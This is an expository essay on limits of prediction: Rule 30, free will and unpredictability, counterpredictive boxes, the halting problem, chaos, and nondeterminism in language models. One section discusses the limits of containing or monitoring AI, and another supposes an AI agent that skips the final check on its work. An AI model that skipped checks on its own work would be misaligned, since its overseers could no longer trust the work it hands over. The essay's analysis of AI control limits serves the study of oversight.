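The new values, read as a binary number, make 30. Start with a single 1 in an endless row of 0s. The cell holding the 1 has a 0 on each side, so its pattern is 010 and it stays 1. The cell to its left has the pattern 001 and the cell to its right has 100, so both become 1. Every other cell has the pattern 000 and stays 0. The later rows follow in the same way:

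| Step | Row (all other cells are 0) | Middle cell |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 111 | 1 |
| 2 | 11001 | 0 |
| 3 | 1101111 | 1 |
| 4 | 110010001 | 1 |
| 5 | 11011110111 | 1 |
| 6 | 1100100001001 | 0 |

The middle cell keeps changing with no obvious pattern. Finding its value at step one million by following the rule takes about half a trillion cell updates. A table of results for whole blocks of cells saves some of this work, but doesn't give the answer directly.

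For some other automata, we can calculate a later row without working through the rows before it. Under Rule 90, a cell becomes 1 if exactly one of its two neighbours is 1. If the first row contains a single 1, the row at step 1,048,576 contains just two, one at each end, and a short formula gives any cell in any other row. Astronomers use a comparable shortcut when they calculate a planet's orbit without following its molecules. Wolfram called a process computationally irreducible if it has no such shortcut, so that the fastest way to find its outcome is to run it step by step.

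Rule 30 looks irreducible, but this is a conjecture. In 2019, when Wolfram offered prizes for work on the middle cells, nobody had proved even that they never settle into a repeating cycle, or that 0 and 1 come up equally often in the long run. Erica Jen had proved the weaker result that two neighbouring columns cannot both settle into a cycle. Wolfram also asked whether finding the nth middle cell always takes at least about n steps of work. More is known about a related automaton, Rule 110, which Matthew Cook proved can carry out any computation. No general method can therefore tell, for every starting row, whether a given pattern will ever appear, though particular runs may still have shortcuts.

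Even if Rule 30 is irreducible, parts of its output are easy to forecast. From step 2 onwards, every row starts with 110, and the fourth cell alternates between 0 and 1, so the row at step one million begins 1100. A fast computer can also forecast a slow one's output by finishing first. If a person with a pencil updates one cell a second and a laptop updates a billion, the laptop can forecast what the person will write.

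### Free will as the lack of a shortcut

Wolfram suggested that the human will appears free because the brain's behaviour is an irreducible computation. Krumm and Müller (2023) note in *Free Agency and Determinism* that he did not define irreducibility exactly in the book where he proposed this. They also cite Selmer Bringsjord's more basic objection that a will can seem free without being free.

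The physicist Seth Lloyd (2013), in *A Turing test for free will*, supports a similar idea with a theorem about "deciders", which answer yes or no to a problem. If each decider must answer within a set time, and silence counts as no, then any general method for predicting their answers must sometimes take longer than the decider itself. Lloyd concludes that a decider cannot in general know its decision without going through the whole decision process or one at least as long. This is why a decision feels open to whoever is making it, even in a deterministic world.

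Lloyd proposes a test of four questions that a decider asks about itself. Does it make decisions? Does it reach them by reasoning that a computer could simulate? Can it model itself and other deciders, at least in part? Can it predict its own decisions beforehand? Anything that honestly answers yes to the first three and no to the last will probably believe that it has free will. A thermostat fails because it has only two internal states and cannot model itself. Lloyd thinks a computer's operating system meets the criteria, though he doesn't infer that it is conscious. The answers are little evidence unless they are honest, since anyone can program a device to print "yes, yes, yes, no", and a language model could have learned those answers from its training text.

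This explains why a choice can feel open to the person making it even when other people can predict it well. Lloyd used to study the menu at a restaurant in Santa Fe for a long time, feeling that anything was possible, but he always ordered the half plate of chile rellenos. His wife knew what he would order from long experience of him, without needing a general method for predicting every decider.

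Krumm and Müller want an account of actual freedom, and they think it doesn't depend on how quickly a choice can be predicted. They imagine a cook called John, whose breakfast depends on his mood. One morning, he might remember his late wife, who was Canadian, and make an omelette with cranberries and maple syrup. The evening before, a machine scanned his apartment and brain, and a computer in a locked safe began calculating his choice. They argue that it makes no difference to John's freedom whether the computer finishes before or after breakfast, but that he has reason to worry if it could get the answer without reproducing his thoughts about his wife. If every successful prediction has to contain a copy of those thoughts, then John, understood as that pattern of thoughts and feelings, is the source of the decision even inside the safe.

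Krumm and Müller call this property computational sourcehood and conjecture that many processes have it, but they did not find a satisfactory definition. Some programs do unnecessary computation, such as calculating a large prime number and then printing nothing, and a predictor can skip those steps. A predictor can also encrypt its copy of a process so that no simple procedure can find it. More powerful search procedures might simulate the process themselves, and would then find a "copy" in a predictor that contained none. Their last attempt requires similar states of the process to correspond to similar states of the predictor, but they leave "similar" undefined.

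Azadi's *Computational Irreducibility as the Foundation of Agency* (2025) makes the bolder claim that real autonomy guarantees unpredictability. On Azadi's definition, an autonomous agent has internal states that its immediate surroundings do not determine, generates some actions from its own internal logic, and reads from and writes to its environment. Azadi argues that such an agent, if it can pursue arbitrary goals, can carry out any computation. There is then no general method for answering some questions about its future behaviour.

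This result is weaker than it sounds, because it concerns whether an agent will do something at any point in an unlimited future. The same questions are unanswerable for an ordinary computer with expandable memory, but we can find out what it will print in the next minute without answering them. The proof also assumes that an autonomous agent has enough internal states to imitate a general-purpose computer, which the definition of an autonomous agent does not require.

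Azadi then says that AI systems cannot have real agency however complex they are, citing Johannes Jaeger's argument that AI remains confined to algorithms. The definition of autonomy doesn't imply this. Voyager seems to meet the definition, since it keeps a library of programs, sets its own tasks and acts on the game world. If Azadi is nevertheless right, agency can't explain why AI is hard to predict.

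Rule 30 is a problem for every attempt to base free will on irreducibility. Nobody has found a shortcut for computing its middle cells, so it is hard to predict, like dice. But it has no goals or beliefs and considers no alternatives, so it makes no choices and isn't free. Krumm and Müller could fairly answer that they are trying to define only sourcehood, which is one aspect of free agency.

*Substantive Agency and Computational Non-Anticipability* (2026) argues that making an agent's decisions hard to compute does not even give it sourcehood, which means being the ultimate source of those decisions. Its example is a person whose character and ways of reasoning were designed by a manipulator. That person might respond to reasons and act without coercion, yet many people would feel that the decisions ultimately came from somewhere else. Making the decisions harder to compute would not remove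 that doubt, because they would still be determined.

### Running a duplicate

Even an irreducible program is exactly predictable to someone who can run a copy of it first. Turing noted that all of a digital computer's later states can be predicted from its state and inputs, and that another digital computer with enough speed and storage can make the prediction. Small errors do not grow as they can in the weather, because the machine's states are clearly separate.

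The owner of Turing's program could have met his challenge to predict its replies without understanding any of the code. They could have loaded the program on a second machine, entered the number and read the reply. With only one machine, they could have saved its state, tried the number, restored that state and run it again. The same method works for a language model if its owner also reproduces the random draws and the hardware's rounding.

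Aaronson thinks this kind of copying matters for freedom. He sets aside arguments like Lloyd's because a forecaster needs only slightly more computing power than the person being predicted. Telling the person the forecast might change their choice, but the forecaster can seal the forecast in an envelope and open it after the person has chosen.

Physics might be a more serious obstacle. Nobody can make an exact copy of an unknown quantum state, a result called the no-cloning theorem. If tiny quantum details in the brain sometimes affect what a person does, perhaps nobody could learn enough about a living brain to give even accurate probabilities for its choices. That would be Knightian freedom, which Aaronson tends to see as necessary for free will. He accepts that a free person's brain may follow physical laws, but he doesn't think a person could be free if someone could actually build a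 machine that predicted all their choices. Such a machine would respond to every situation as the person would, and he sees no way to distinguish it from a second copy of them. He thinks whether brains can be predicted this way is an open scientific question, and he remains sceptical of his own theory.

By this standard, an AI running on an ordinary digital computer is not free, because its owner can copy it exactly. Adding a random number generator would not make it free, because the owner would still know the probabilities. Aaronson himself raises an awkward case in which an AI settles close decisions by using the movements of a gerbil in a box, and nobody can put reliable probabilities on those movements. The AI would apparently be free with the gerbil connected and a mere mechanism without it, though its conversation would seem equally intelligent either way. This suggests that even Knightian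 unpredictability does not make an agent free if it comes from outside the agent's own reasoning.

Aaronson's view supports the second line of the popular argument, that whatever has free will is unpredictable, but it makes the first line false for AI on ordinary computers. On List's view, such an AI could have free will and still be predictable to anyone who has a copy of it.

Predicting an AI's behavior by running a copy first has practical limits. The copy costs about as much to run as the original, so a company that did this for every conversation would roughly double its computing bill. Running the copy also takes time, and a self-driving car that has to brake at once cannot wait. An agent's copy might send the same emails and delete the same files as the original, unless its owner runs it in a simulated environment.

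The hardest limit on prediction is that future inputs are unknown. A chatbot's owner can replay a past conversation, but running tomorrow's in advance would require knowing what the user will type. Trying many possible inputs helps only a short way ahead. If the outside world can respond to each of an agent's actions in ten ways, twenty actions lead to 10^20 possible histories, and trying them all at a billion a second would take over 3,000 years. Voyager is easier to predict in one respect, because its users can save the Minecraft world along with the agent's library and records. But GPT-4, which chose Voyager's actions, ran on OpenAI's computers, so the researchers who built Voyager could not duplicate it.

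## A machine that does the opposite of what is predicted

Sometimes one of a machine's future inputs is the forecast itself, and then even complete knowledge of the machine may not help.

A box with a red lamp and a green lamp could light the green one when someone enters the forecast "red", and the red one when someone enters "green". Ismael (2019) describes such a box in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences* and sees nothing exotic in it, since any system that turns two inputs into two outputs can work this way.

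Suppose a forecaster with the wiring diagram and unlimited computing power has to enter a forecast at noon, and the box lights a lamp one minute later:

1. If the forecaster enters "red", the green lamp comes on and the forecast is wrong.
2. If the forecaster enters "green", the red lamp comes on and the forecast is wrong.
3. The slot accepts nothing else, so every possible forecast is wrong.

Let P be the lamp the forecaster predicts and A the lamp that comes on. A correct forecast needs P = A, but the box is wired so that A = not-P. Together these give P = not-P, which has no solution. Better data or a faster computer would not help, because the forecaster already knows everything relevant about the box. The forecaster would do better predicting tosses of a fair coin, where half of all guesses are right on average.

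But a silent observer can predict the box perfectly. Anyone who sees the forecaster enter "red" knows the green lamp will come on, and anyone who can predict the forecaster knows it before noon. The forecaster could also write "green" on paper, seal it in an envelope as Aaronson suggests, and enter "red" in the slot. The sealed prediction would be correct every time. A duplicate of the box is less useful, because it needs a forecast too. If the forecaster enters "red" in the duplicate and its green lamp comes on, entering "green" in the original will turn on the red lamp.

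### MacKay and Scriven

Philosophers first discussed this problem as one about people. In a 1960 paper on the logical indeterminacy of a free choice, Donald MacKay, a physicist who turned to neuroscience, assumed for the sake of argument that the brain is as deterministic as a clock. Suppose a scientist works out from a woman's brain state that she will order tea. If she believed this prediction, her brain state would change, and the scientist's description of it would be out of date. The scientist could write a new description that allows for her belief, but it would be accurate only if she believed it, so she would not be mistaken to reject it. MacKay concluded that she is not logically bound to accept any forecast of her choice before she makes it, and that until then the choice is "logically indeterminate".

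Rummens and Cuypers (2009), in *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*, object to the idea of truth behind MacKay's argument. MacKay counts a forecast as true only if it would stay true whether or not the person heard and believed it. By that standard, no statement about a future human action is true or false. Ordinarily, a written prediction that someone will order tea is true if she orders tea, even if showing her the prediction would have changed her mind.

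Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, imagines a predictor and an avoider. The avoider wants above all to prove the predictor wrong, knows what information the predictor has, and can calculate whatever follows from it before she has to choose. If the information implies that she will turn left, she works this out and turns right, so the information implied something false. Scriven concludes that accurate information about her cannot imply any particular choice. His argument doesn't require anyone to tell her the prediction. A secret prediction is still a prediction, he says, but here the predictor cannot even make one.

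Scriven proposes an experiment to answer the objection that he could not defy someone who knew everything about him. An assistant announces a guess about whether he will turn his head left or right, and he turns the other way. An all-knowing psychologist would also have had to say left or right, so each guess has one chance in two of matching what the psychologist would have said. After ten rounds, the chance that no guess matched is 1 in 1,024. Scriven calls this proof that he has "free will" in the sense he needs, but he admits that responding to words like this is a fairly trivial feat. The lamp box can do it too, and he accepts that a programmer could easily build an avoider.

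He concludes more broadly that psychologists will never know enough to predict everything that other psychologists do, and that determinism does not imply that everything is predictable in principle, although someone could still explain the avoider's choice afterwards.

### Who finishes calculating first

In *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, David Lewis and Jane Shelby Richardson identify a gap in Scriven's proof. The proof rests on the assumption that the predictor and the avoider can both finish their calculations, even though each calculation may depend on how long the other one is. Lewis and Richardson call this assumption the Compatibility Premise and see no reason to accept it.

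Suppose the predictor and the avoider can each finish only by doing at least one more step than the other. If the avoider can do 1,000 steps, a predictor who can do 1,001 will finish, and the avoider will have to choose without knowing the prediction, but an avoider who can do 1,002 steps will escape that predictor. No pair of numbers lets both finish. Scriven wanted to show that some avoider can escape every predictor, but this does not follow from the fact that for every predictor there may be some avoider who escapes. Removing all limits on the number of steps does not help his argument, because then both might go on forever.

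The lamp box doesn't have this gap, because the forecaster finishes at noon and hands over the result, and the box needs only one step to respond. Rummens and Cuypers therefore base their version of the puzzle on forecasts revealed at a fixed time before the action.

### A true book about the future

Alvin Goldman thought that a person could read a true account of their own future. He told a story about this in 1968, which Futility Closet's *Future Perfect* (2012) reprints. In the story, Goldman finds an old book in a library that describes everything he does in his life, including reading the book. To prove it wrong, he looks up an entry for eighteen minutes ahead, which says that he is reading that sentence, and resolves not to read it then. He closes the book, but later returns to a passage about his past and loses track of time. At 3:21 he remembers his plan, but thinks that the entry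 was for 3:19 and that he has already proved the book wrong. He looks up the entry to make sure, and it says that he is reading it at 3:21.

Goldman argues that a determined world containing true predictions of people's actions could look very much like ours. His story of reading a book of such predictions is consistent only because he is absent-minded. Rummens and Cuypers reply that such a book can exist only if its reader happens to react to every entry in a way that makes it true, which they regard as a quirky exception. Nobody could write such a book for the lamp box because, unlike an absent-minded reader, the box always does the opposite of what is predicted.

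They explain the puzzle by distinguishing a predictor inside the world from one outside it. In a deterministic world, the initial state U₀ fixes both the forecast P and the action A, so P = g(U₀) and A = h(U₀) for some functions g and h. An outside predictor makes a separate forecast, P*, which has no effect on the world, so it can always make P* = A by working out A and copying the answer. An inside predictor needs P = A, but the initial state fixes both, and nothing guarantees that they match. If the inside predictor enters "red" whenever no consistent answer exists, then P is red, A is green and the outside predictor correctly writes "green".

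This also shows what was wrong with Scriven's conclusion. Full information about the world implies what the avoider will do, but the predictor cannot produce that answer without making it false.

A predictor can still make good forecasts from inside the universe. An astronomer can safely ignore the tiny gravitational effect their calculations have on Jupiter. In practice, a predictor only needs to keep the forecast, and any visible reaction to it, from reaching whatever the forecast is about.

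Ismael gives another reason why nobody inside the world could be Laplace's all-knowing intelligence. To be certain of what will happen here in one minute, a predictor needs to know about everything that could affect this place by then, including light now leaving a point almost a light-minute away. According to relativity, no signal about that light can arrive before the light itself. This limits certainty, but it hardly matters for a box on a table, because such distant events will almost never disturb it.

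### What the box shows about free will

Like Rule 30, the box has no goals and weighs no options, so it is not free on List's account or any other that requires agency. Yet nobody can give it a correct forecast of what it will do, so this kind of unpredictability is not enough for free will. Rummens and Cuypers, like List, think it isn't necessary either, since a man can freely help his neighbour mend a shed exactly as someone predicted.

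They suggest that freedom may instead involve what they call take-it-or-leave-it control. The lamp box defies every forecast and a "fatalist" box always lights the predicted lamp, but a person can consider the reasons for going along with a forecast or defying it. For example, someone might defy a forecast after learning that its author was using it to manipulate them. They might also decide not to act on a wish they had taken for their own after learning that it came from some biological mechanism. This kind of control seems a more plausible part of free will than contrariness, because it depends on the person's reasons.

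Philosophers still disagree about whether any of this supports compatibilism. *The Paradox of Predictability* suggests that being able to do the opposite of what others tell us they expect gives us a concrete, practical kind of freedom, which deterministic laws allow. Syrakos (2024) argues in *Free will and the paradox of predictability* that the paradox gives compatibilists no support. On the main question, Syrakos seems to be right. Incompatibilists worry that the past already fixes what a person will do, and the outside observer's success shows that in a deterministic world it does. But the paradox does remove a different worry, that determinism would leave people powerless to defy a forecast of their own choice once they heard it, because even a simple box can defy a forecast it receives.

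### Forecasts that make themselves true

Publishing a forecast can make it false even if nobody is trying to defy it. In Scriven's example, an insurance agent refuses to cover a driver with a terrible record. The driver realises that the agent expects another accident, drives more carefully and avoids one. Such a forecast is self-defeating. A forecast can also be self-fulfilling, as when a president predicts an economic depression and frightened people stop spending.

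In 1954, the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani and, in a separate paper, Herbert Simon proved that a forecaster can sometimes allow for these reactions and publish a figure that comes true. The main condition is that the reaction is continuous, meaning that it never jumps when the forecast changes slightly.

Suppose that an AI agent reads a published forecast of how often it will skip the final check on its work. The higher the forecast, the more often it does the check. The share of runs in which it skips the check is 0.8 minus half the published forecast:

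| Published forecast | Share of runs that skip the check |
|---|---|
| 0% | 80% |
| 40% | 60% |
| 53.3% | 53.3% |
| 80% | 40% |
| 100% | 30% |

The forecast that comes true is the solution of p = 0.8 − 0.5p, which is about 0.533. A forecaster who doesn't know the formula could find this figure by publishing each result as the next forecast. Starting from 80%, the results are 40%, 60%, 50%, 55% and 52.5%, which approach 53.3%. This method doesn't always work. If the share were 1 − p, forecasts starting at 80% would alternate between 80% and 20% and never reach 50%, the forecast that would come true.

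A graph with the published forecast along the bottom and the resulting share up the side shows why a continuous response guarantees a correct forecast. Correct forecasts lie on the diagonal from 0% to 100%. The response curve can't start below the diagonal, because no share is less than 0%, or end above it, because no share is more than 100%. Since the curve has no breaks, it must touch the diagonal somewhere.

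There may be more than one forecast that would come true if published. If a bank's customers all leave their money in when they expect no withdrawals, and all take it out when they expect a panic, either forecast will come true if they believe it. Whoever publishes the forecast then chooses the outcome as well as predicting it. Ismael gives a pure case, in which someone asks a machine what answer it is about to display, and any answer it displays will be correct.

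The 1954 result does not apply to the lamp box because the box's response jumps. Suppose the box accepts any percentage chance of red as a forecast, then lights the red lamp if the forecast is below 50% and the green lamp otherwise. On the graph, the actual chance of red is 100% for forecasts below 50% and 0% for all others, so it jumps across the diagonal without touching it. If the box instead chose at random, lighting the red lamp with a probability of 100% minus the forecast, a forecast of 50% would be correct, but no more useful than the same forecast about a coin toss.

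Scriven missed this when he claimed that an avoider can falsify percentages as easily as single predictions. In his example, if the predictor says the avoider will choose from one half of her options r% of the time, she does so (100 − r)% of the time. Her rule falsifies every forecast except 50%, which comes true. To falsify every forecast, she needs a discontinuous rule.

But he was right that real responses can jump. Suppose 55% of voters favour a candidate, but a group making up 10% of the electorate will desert the candidate if a forecast shows a win. Any published figure above 50% leads to a result of 45%, and any other figure leads to 55%, so no forecast is correct. If the group made up only 3%, a forecast of 52% would come true. Scriven adds that Simon's method relies on the forecaster knowing what the voters don't, namely how they would have voted without a forecast and how they respond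 to one. A rich enough contrarian could buy the same information and use it to make the forecast wrong.

### The halting problem

The most famous result about the limits of computers uses the same trick as the lamp box. Some programs eventually stop, or "halt", while others run for ever. Suppose that someone had written a program H that could take any program and any input, always finish, and say correctly whether that program would halt on that input. A programmer could then use H to write a contrary program, C:

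1. C receives the text of a program X.
2. It uses H to find out whether X would halt if X received its own text as input.
3. If H answers "halts", C goes into an endless loop. If H answers "runs for ever", C stops.

When C receives its own text, it runs for ever if H predicts that it will halt, and halts if H predicts that it will run for ever. H is wrong either way, so no such program can exist. Turing proved this in 1936, and Alonzo Church independently proved an equivalent result.

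Like Scriven's avoider, C doesn't need to be told the forecast, because it contains a copy of the forecaster. Lewis and Richardson's objection doesn't apply to C, because the proof assumes that H always finishes, so C can always respond.

If H were replaced with a program that runs X and waits, C would start a copy of itself, which would start another copy, and so on for ever. No answer would ever appear, though a person who understood the code could see at once that C never halts. The halting problem also differs from computational irreducibility. Someone who wants the millionth row of an irreducible process will get it after enough work, but someone waiting for a program to halt may never find out whether it will.

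### From halting to harm

In 1953, Henry Gordon Rice extended the result to almost everything people might want to know about what programs do. He proved that if some programs have a certain property of behaviour and others lack it, no general procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it has that property. Rice's theorem doesn't cover facts about a program's text, such as how many lines it has.

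*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) sets out the standard proof. Suppose a procedure could recognise every program that behaves like a calculator. To find out whether some program M halts on an input w, we could write a new program that first runs M on w, ignores the result, and then behaves like a calculator. The new program behaves like a calculator if M halts on w, and never answers anything if it doesn't. The procedure would therefore solve the halting problem, so it cannot exist.

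*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) applies this reasoning to dangerous AI. The paper describes a program that runs another program, M, on an input w and then harms people. It causes harm exactly when M halts, so a procedure that could always tell whether a program will cause harm would solve the halting problem. The paper assumes that a superintelligence, an AI far more intelligent than any human, could run any program. It concludes that no procedure can contain such an AI, which would mean stopping it whenever it would do harm and letting it act otherwise.

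The proof is correct, but the paper's title suggests a stronger result. A guard that blocked every program would never let a harmful one through. It would fail only the second half of the definition, by blocking harmless programs too. A more useful guard could approve only the programs it had proved safe and block everything else. Alfonseca and colleagues showed that such a guard must sometimes block a harmless program, but not how often, or whether anyone would need the programs it blocked.

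### What the theorems leave open

All these theorems are about procedures that have to work for every program. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, gives the example of a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops. Anyone can predict what it will do. Similarly, no procedure can settle every mathematical statement, but mathematicians have still proved Pythagoras' theorem. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that if the argument ruled out predictable AI, it would also rule out reliable calculators.

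Particular programs can still be very hard to analyse. Alfonseca and colleagues discuss "busy beavers", tiny programs that do as much as possible before halting. One has only five internal states but runs for 47,176,870 steps. When they wrote, nobody knew whether another five-state program could run longer before halting, because about 40 candidates remained unsettled. An online collaboration settled them in 2024 and proved that none does. So people can settle hard cases one by one, but even tiny programs may take decades to analyse.

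A time limit also removes the theoretical barrier, because anyone can find out what a program does in its first million steps on a known input by running it for a million steps. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) therefore proposes that developers build AI systems that always halt after a finite number of steps. That makes many questions answerable in principle, but there may be far too many inputs to try them all, as with an agent's possible histories. Halting also doesn't guarantee safety, since a program can do harm before it stops.

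The most promising approach is to write programs so that people can check them. A loop that counts down from ten to zero always stops, so a programmer who uses only such loops knows that the program will halt. Engineers have used formal verification, which proves mathematically that a program meets its specification, for train scheduling and an operating system. Researchers have also proved limits on what particular neural networks will do.

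Alfonseca and colleagues doubt that these methods can work for superintelligence, because an AI could not solve problems such as epidemics and poverty if its programs and inputs were tightly restricted. CSER replies that an AI's designers could prevent it from running arbitrary programs, and that useful work doesn't require running them. Today's agents make that reply harder to accept. Voyager writes and runs new code all the time, and Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that a language model with external memory can in principle carry out any computation.

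However, a guard can sometimes prevent harm without understanding the code. If the computer that runs an agent's programs has no connection to a bank, those programs can't transfer money, whether or not they halt. The guard then has to check the connections, which is a much smaller task than analysing every program the agent might write. The guarantee holds only if that check is correct, and it does not cover harm by other routes, such as bad advice to a person who can make the transfer.

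Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also offer a broader argument that doesn't depend on computability theory. They assume, much as Lloyd concluded, that an intelligent system has to deliberate before it can be certain what it will decide. If a simple procedure could predict whether an AI would act safely, the AI could use it to predict its own decisions before deliberating. They conclude that no such procedure can exist for a sufficiently intelligent AI.

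Like the Mind Matters article, this argument sets too high a standard for a safety forecast. An AI could learn that it would not harm anyone and still have to work out how to do its job. If it were built like the lamp box, telling it the forecast would make the forecast false, but intelligence alone gives an AI no reason to do the opposite of what is predicted.

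## Weather and language models: small differences that grow

Unlike the lamp box, a storm does not react to its forecast, and physicists know the laws that govern it. Yet nobody can predict whether it will rain on a particular afternoon two months from now. Edward Lorenz, a meteorologist at MIT, found one reason by accident around 1960.

Lorenz was simulating a simplified atmosphere with twelve variables. *Chaos at fifty* (Motter and Campbell, 2013) reprints his account. He wanted a closer look at one stretch of simulated weather, so he stopped the computer, typed in a line of numbers from an earlier printout and restarted it. When he came back from coffee about an hour later, the computer had simulated two months of weather that looked nothing like the first run. He suspected a weak vacuum tube, but the new numbers had matched the old ones at first, then differed in the last decimal place,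 then in the place before that. The differences had doubled about every four simulated days.

The cause was rounding, because the computer calculated with more digits than it printed and Lorenz had typed in the printed ones. Science News' *Born half a century ago, chaos theory languished for years* gives the example of .506127, which the printout shortened to .506. After twelve doublings, that difference of 0.000127 grows to about 0.52, as large as the number itself. At four days per doubling, this takes 48 days, which fits Lorenz's report that all resemblance disappeared in the second month.

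Lorenz published the discovery in 1963. One meteorologist remarked that, if Lorenz was right, one flap of a seagull's wings could change the weather forever. The title of a lecture Lorenz gave in 1972 used a butterfly instead.

### The horizon of a chaotic forecast

Chaos is deterministic change in which tiny initial differences grow exponentially. The Lyapunov exponent, λ, measures how fast they grow. If two runs start a very small distance d₀ apart, their distance after time t is roughly

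d(t) ≈ d₀ e^(λt)

until it becomes too large to grow further. When λ is positive the runs separate, and when it is negative they come together. A doubling every four days gives λ = ln 2 / 4, or about 0.17 per day. Chaos also requires the system to stay within bounds. The gap between two savings accounts can grow exponentially too, but nobody finds compound interest hard to forecast.

Solving the formula for time gives the horizon. If a is the largest error a forecaster can accept, the forecast is good until

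T = (1/λ) ln(a / d₀)

Suppose that errors double at every step, the first measurement is wrong by one millionth, and the forecaster can accept an error of one tenth. The error can then grow 100,000-fold before the forecast becomes unacceptable. Sixteen doublings multiply it by 65,536 and seventeen by 131,072, so the forecast horizon is about 17 steps. An instrument a thousand times more accurate would reduce the first error to one billionth, but it would extend the horizon by only about 10 steps, because ten doublings multiply an error by 1,024.

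Small differences can grow even under a rule simple enough for a pocket calculator. The rule replaces a number x between 0 and 1 with 4x(1 − x), then repeats. Its Lyapunov exponent is ln 2 for almost every starting value, so small errors double at each step on average.

| Step | Starting from 0.3 | Starting from 0.300001 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.300000 | 0.300001 | 0.000001 |
| 5 | 0.08795 | 0.08793 | 0.00002 |
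| 10 | 0.0434 | 0.0430 | 0.0005 |
| 15 | 0.177 | 0.151 | 0.026 |
| 18 | 0.106 | 0.002 | 0.104 |
| 20 | 0.942 | 0.033 | 0.909 |

The difference first passes one tenth at step 18, close to the estimate of 17.

This rule also shows that chaos is different from computational irreducibility. It has a shortcut: if the starting value is sin²θ, the value after n steps is sin²(2ⁿθ). The formula doesn't help someone who knows the starting value to only six digits, because it multiplies their error just as the step-by-step calculation does. Rule 30, by contrast, has no known shortcut, even though its starting row is known exactly.

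### Ensembles and averages

Weather forecasters cannot remove this error, but they can find out how much it matters on a given day. They run the simulation dozens of times from slightly different starting points, all consistent with the measurements. This set of runs is called an ensemble. If it rains in 35 of 50 runs, a simple forecast is a 70% chance of rain. Forecasters can check such probabilities with the Brier score. The runs agree closely at first and then spread out. Once they vary as much as past weather on that date has varied, the forecast is no better than the historical base rate. On days when the runs spread slowly, forecasters can trust a longer forecast.

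Long-run averages can stay predictable after individual paths become unpredictable. Knowing x to six digits is not enough to predict whether the calculator rule will give a value below 0.25 at step 1,000. Over a long run, however, a third of the values will be below 0.25 from almost every starting point. Similarly, nobody can forecast the rain in Paris for a date ten years away, but July there will be warmer than January, because that depends on sunlight and not on the exact state of today's winds.

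Simulated averages remain useful despite rounding errors. Motter and Campbell explain that, for a given length of time, a chaotic simulation with rounding errors stays close to the exact path from a slightly different starting point. Lorenz's second run was therefore just as representative of his model's weather as the first.

### One prompt, a thousand times

Language models also give different answers to the same question. Most of this variation comes from deliberate sampling. Setting the temperature to zero removes the sampling, but the answers may still differ because of how computers add numbers.

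A computer keeps only a limited number of digits, so the order in which it adds numbers can change the result. In a common number format, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ equals 0, because the 0.1 is lost to rounding, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) equals 0.1. A large language model does billions of additions for every token.

For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, researchers at Thinking Machines Lab gave an open model, Qwen3-235B, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. They got 80 different answers, and the most common appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, which included Feynman's date of birth. Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City".

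The researchers traced the problem to batch size, the number of requests a server handles together. Many engineers had blamed the graphics chips (GPUs), whose parallel processors can finish in a different order each time. Batches get larger when the server is busier, and the software adds numbers in a different order for different batch sizes. An answer can therefore depend on how many other people are using the server. This looks like chance to a user, who cannot see the traffic, but an operator who recorded every batch could in principle reproduce the answer.

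The researchers rewrote the relevant operations to add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. All 1,000 answers were then identical, but the software ran more slowly. In a test with a smaller model, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with the usual software and 42 seconds with the faster of two repeatable versions. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how another widely used system for running models adopted the fix the same month.

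Rounding can change a model's answer about Feynman's birthplace from Queens to New York City, which hardly matters because both are true, but it can do more damage when a model reasons at length. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran models at temperature zero on twelve combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. Across the twelve, one small reasoning model's score on a set of competition mathematics problems had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points, and the length of its answer to a given problem had a standard deviation of about 9,000 tokens. The runs diverged where two tokens were almost equally likely. In one example, the model gave "know" a 49.75% chance and "have" 43.91% on one set-up, but gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64% on another.

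### Changing the words

A user can also get a different answer by rewording the question. This is a separate problem from rounding, because the input has changed and a model is supposed to respond to words. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) therefore measure consistency and robustness separately in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. Consistency is whether an agent behaves the same way when nothing changes, while robustness includes treating "cancel my subscription" and "end my plan" alike. The researchers tested 15 models and found that large gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability.

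Small changes in a prompt's wording can change a language model's answers. *Numerical Instability and Chaos* (Islam, Villarreal and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which changing the persona assigned in the prompt turned 13.78% of a model's correct answers into wrong ones.

Vague wording can also make an agent less consistent even when the wording stays the same. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that operate a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. An agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5 solved 45% of the tasks in all three runs. When the researchers rewrote the instructions to specify exactly what counted as success, this rose to 58%. Some of the original variation came from agents interpreting the same ambiguous request differently from run to run.

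### How early differences spread through long tasks

An agent's early words affect which tools it uses, and the results affect everything it does afterwards. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs of coding agents on a test of 500 real software problems. The same agent's overall score differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between the best and worst of ten runs. For one agent, two runs of the same task typically diverged at the fifth token with ordinary sampling and at the 56th at temperature zero.

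In one task, the agent had to add a feature to Django, a toolkit for building websites. Two runs at temperature zero began with the same 93 tokens. Then the first continued with "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the second with "Let me check the Django source code". The first run searched a single file, put its new code in the wrong place and failed. The second searched a whole folder, read more of the code and succeeded.

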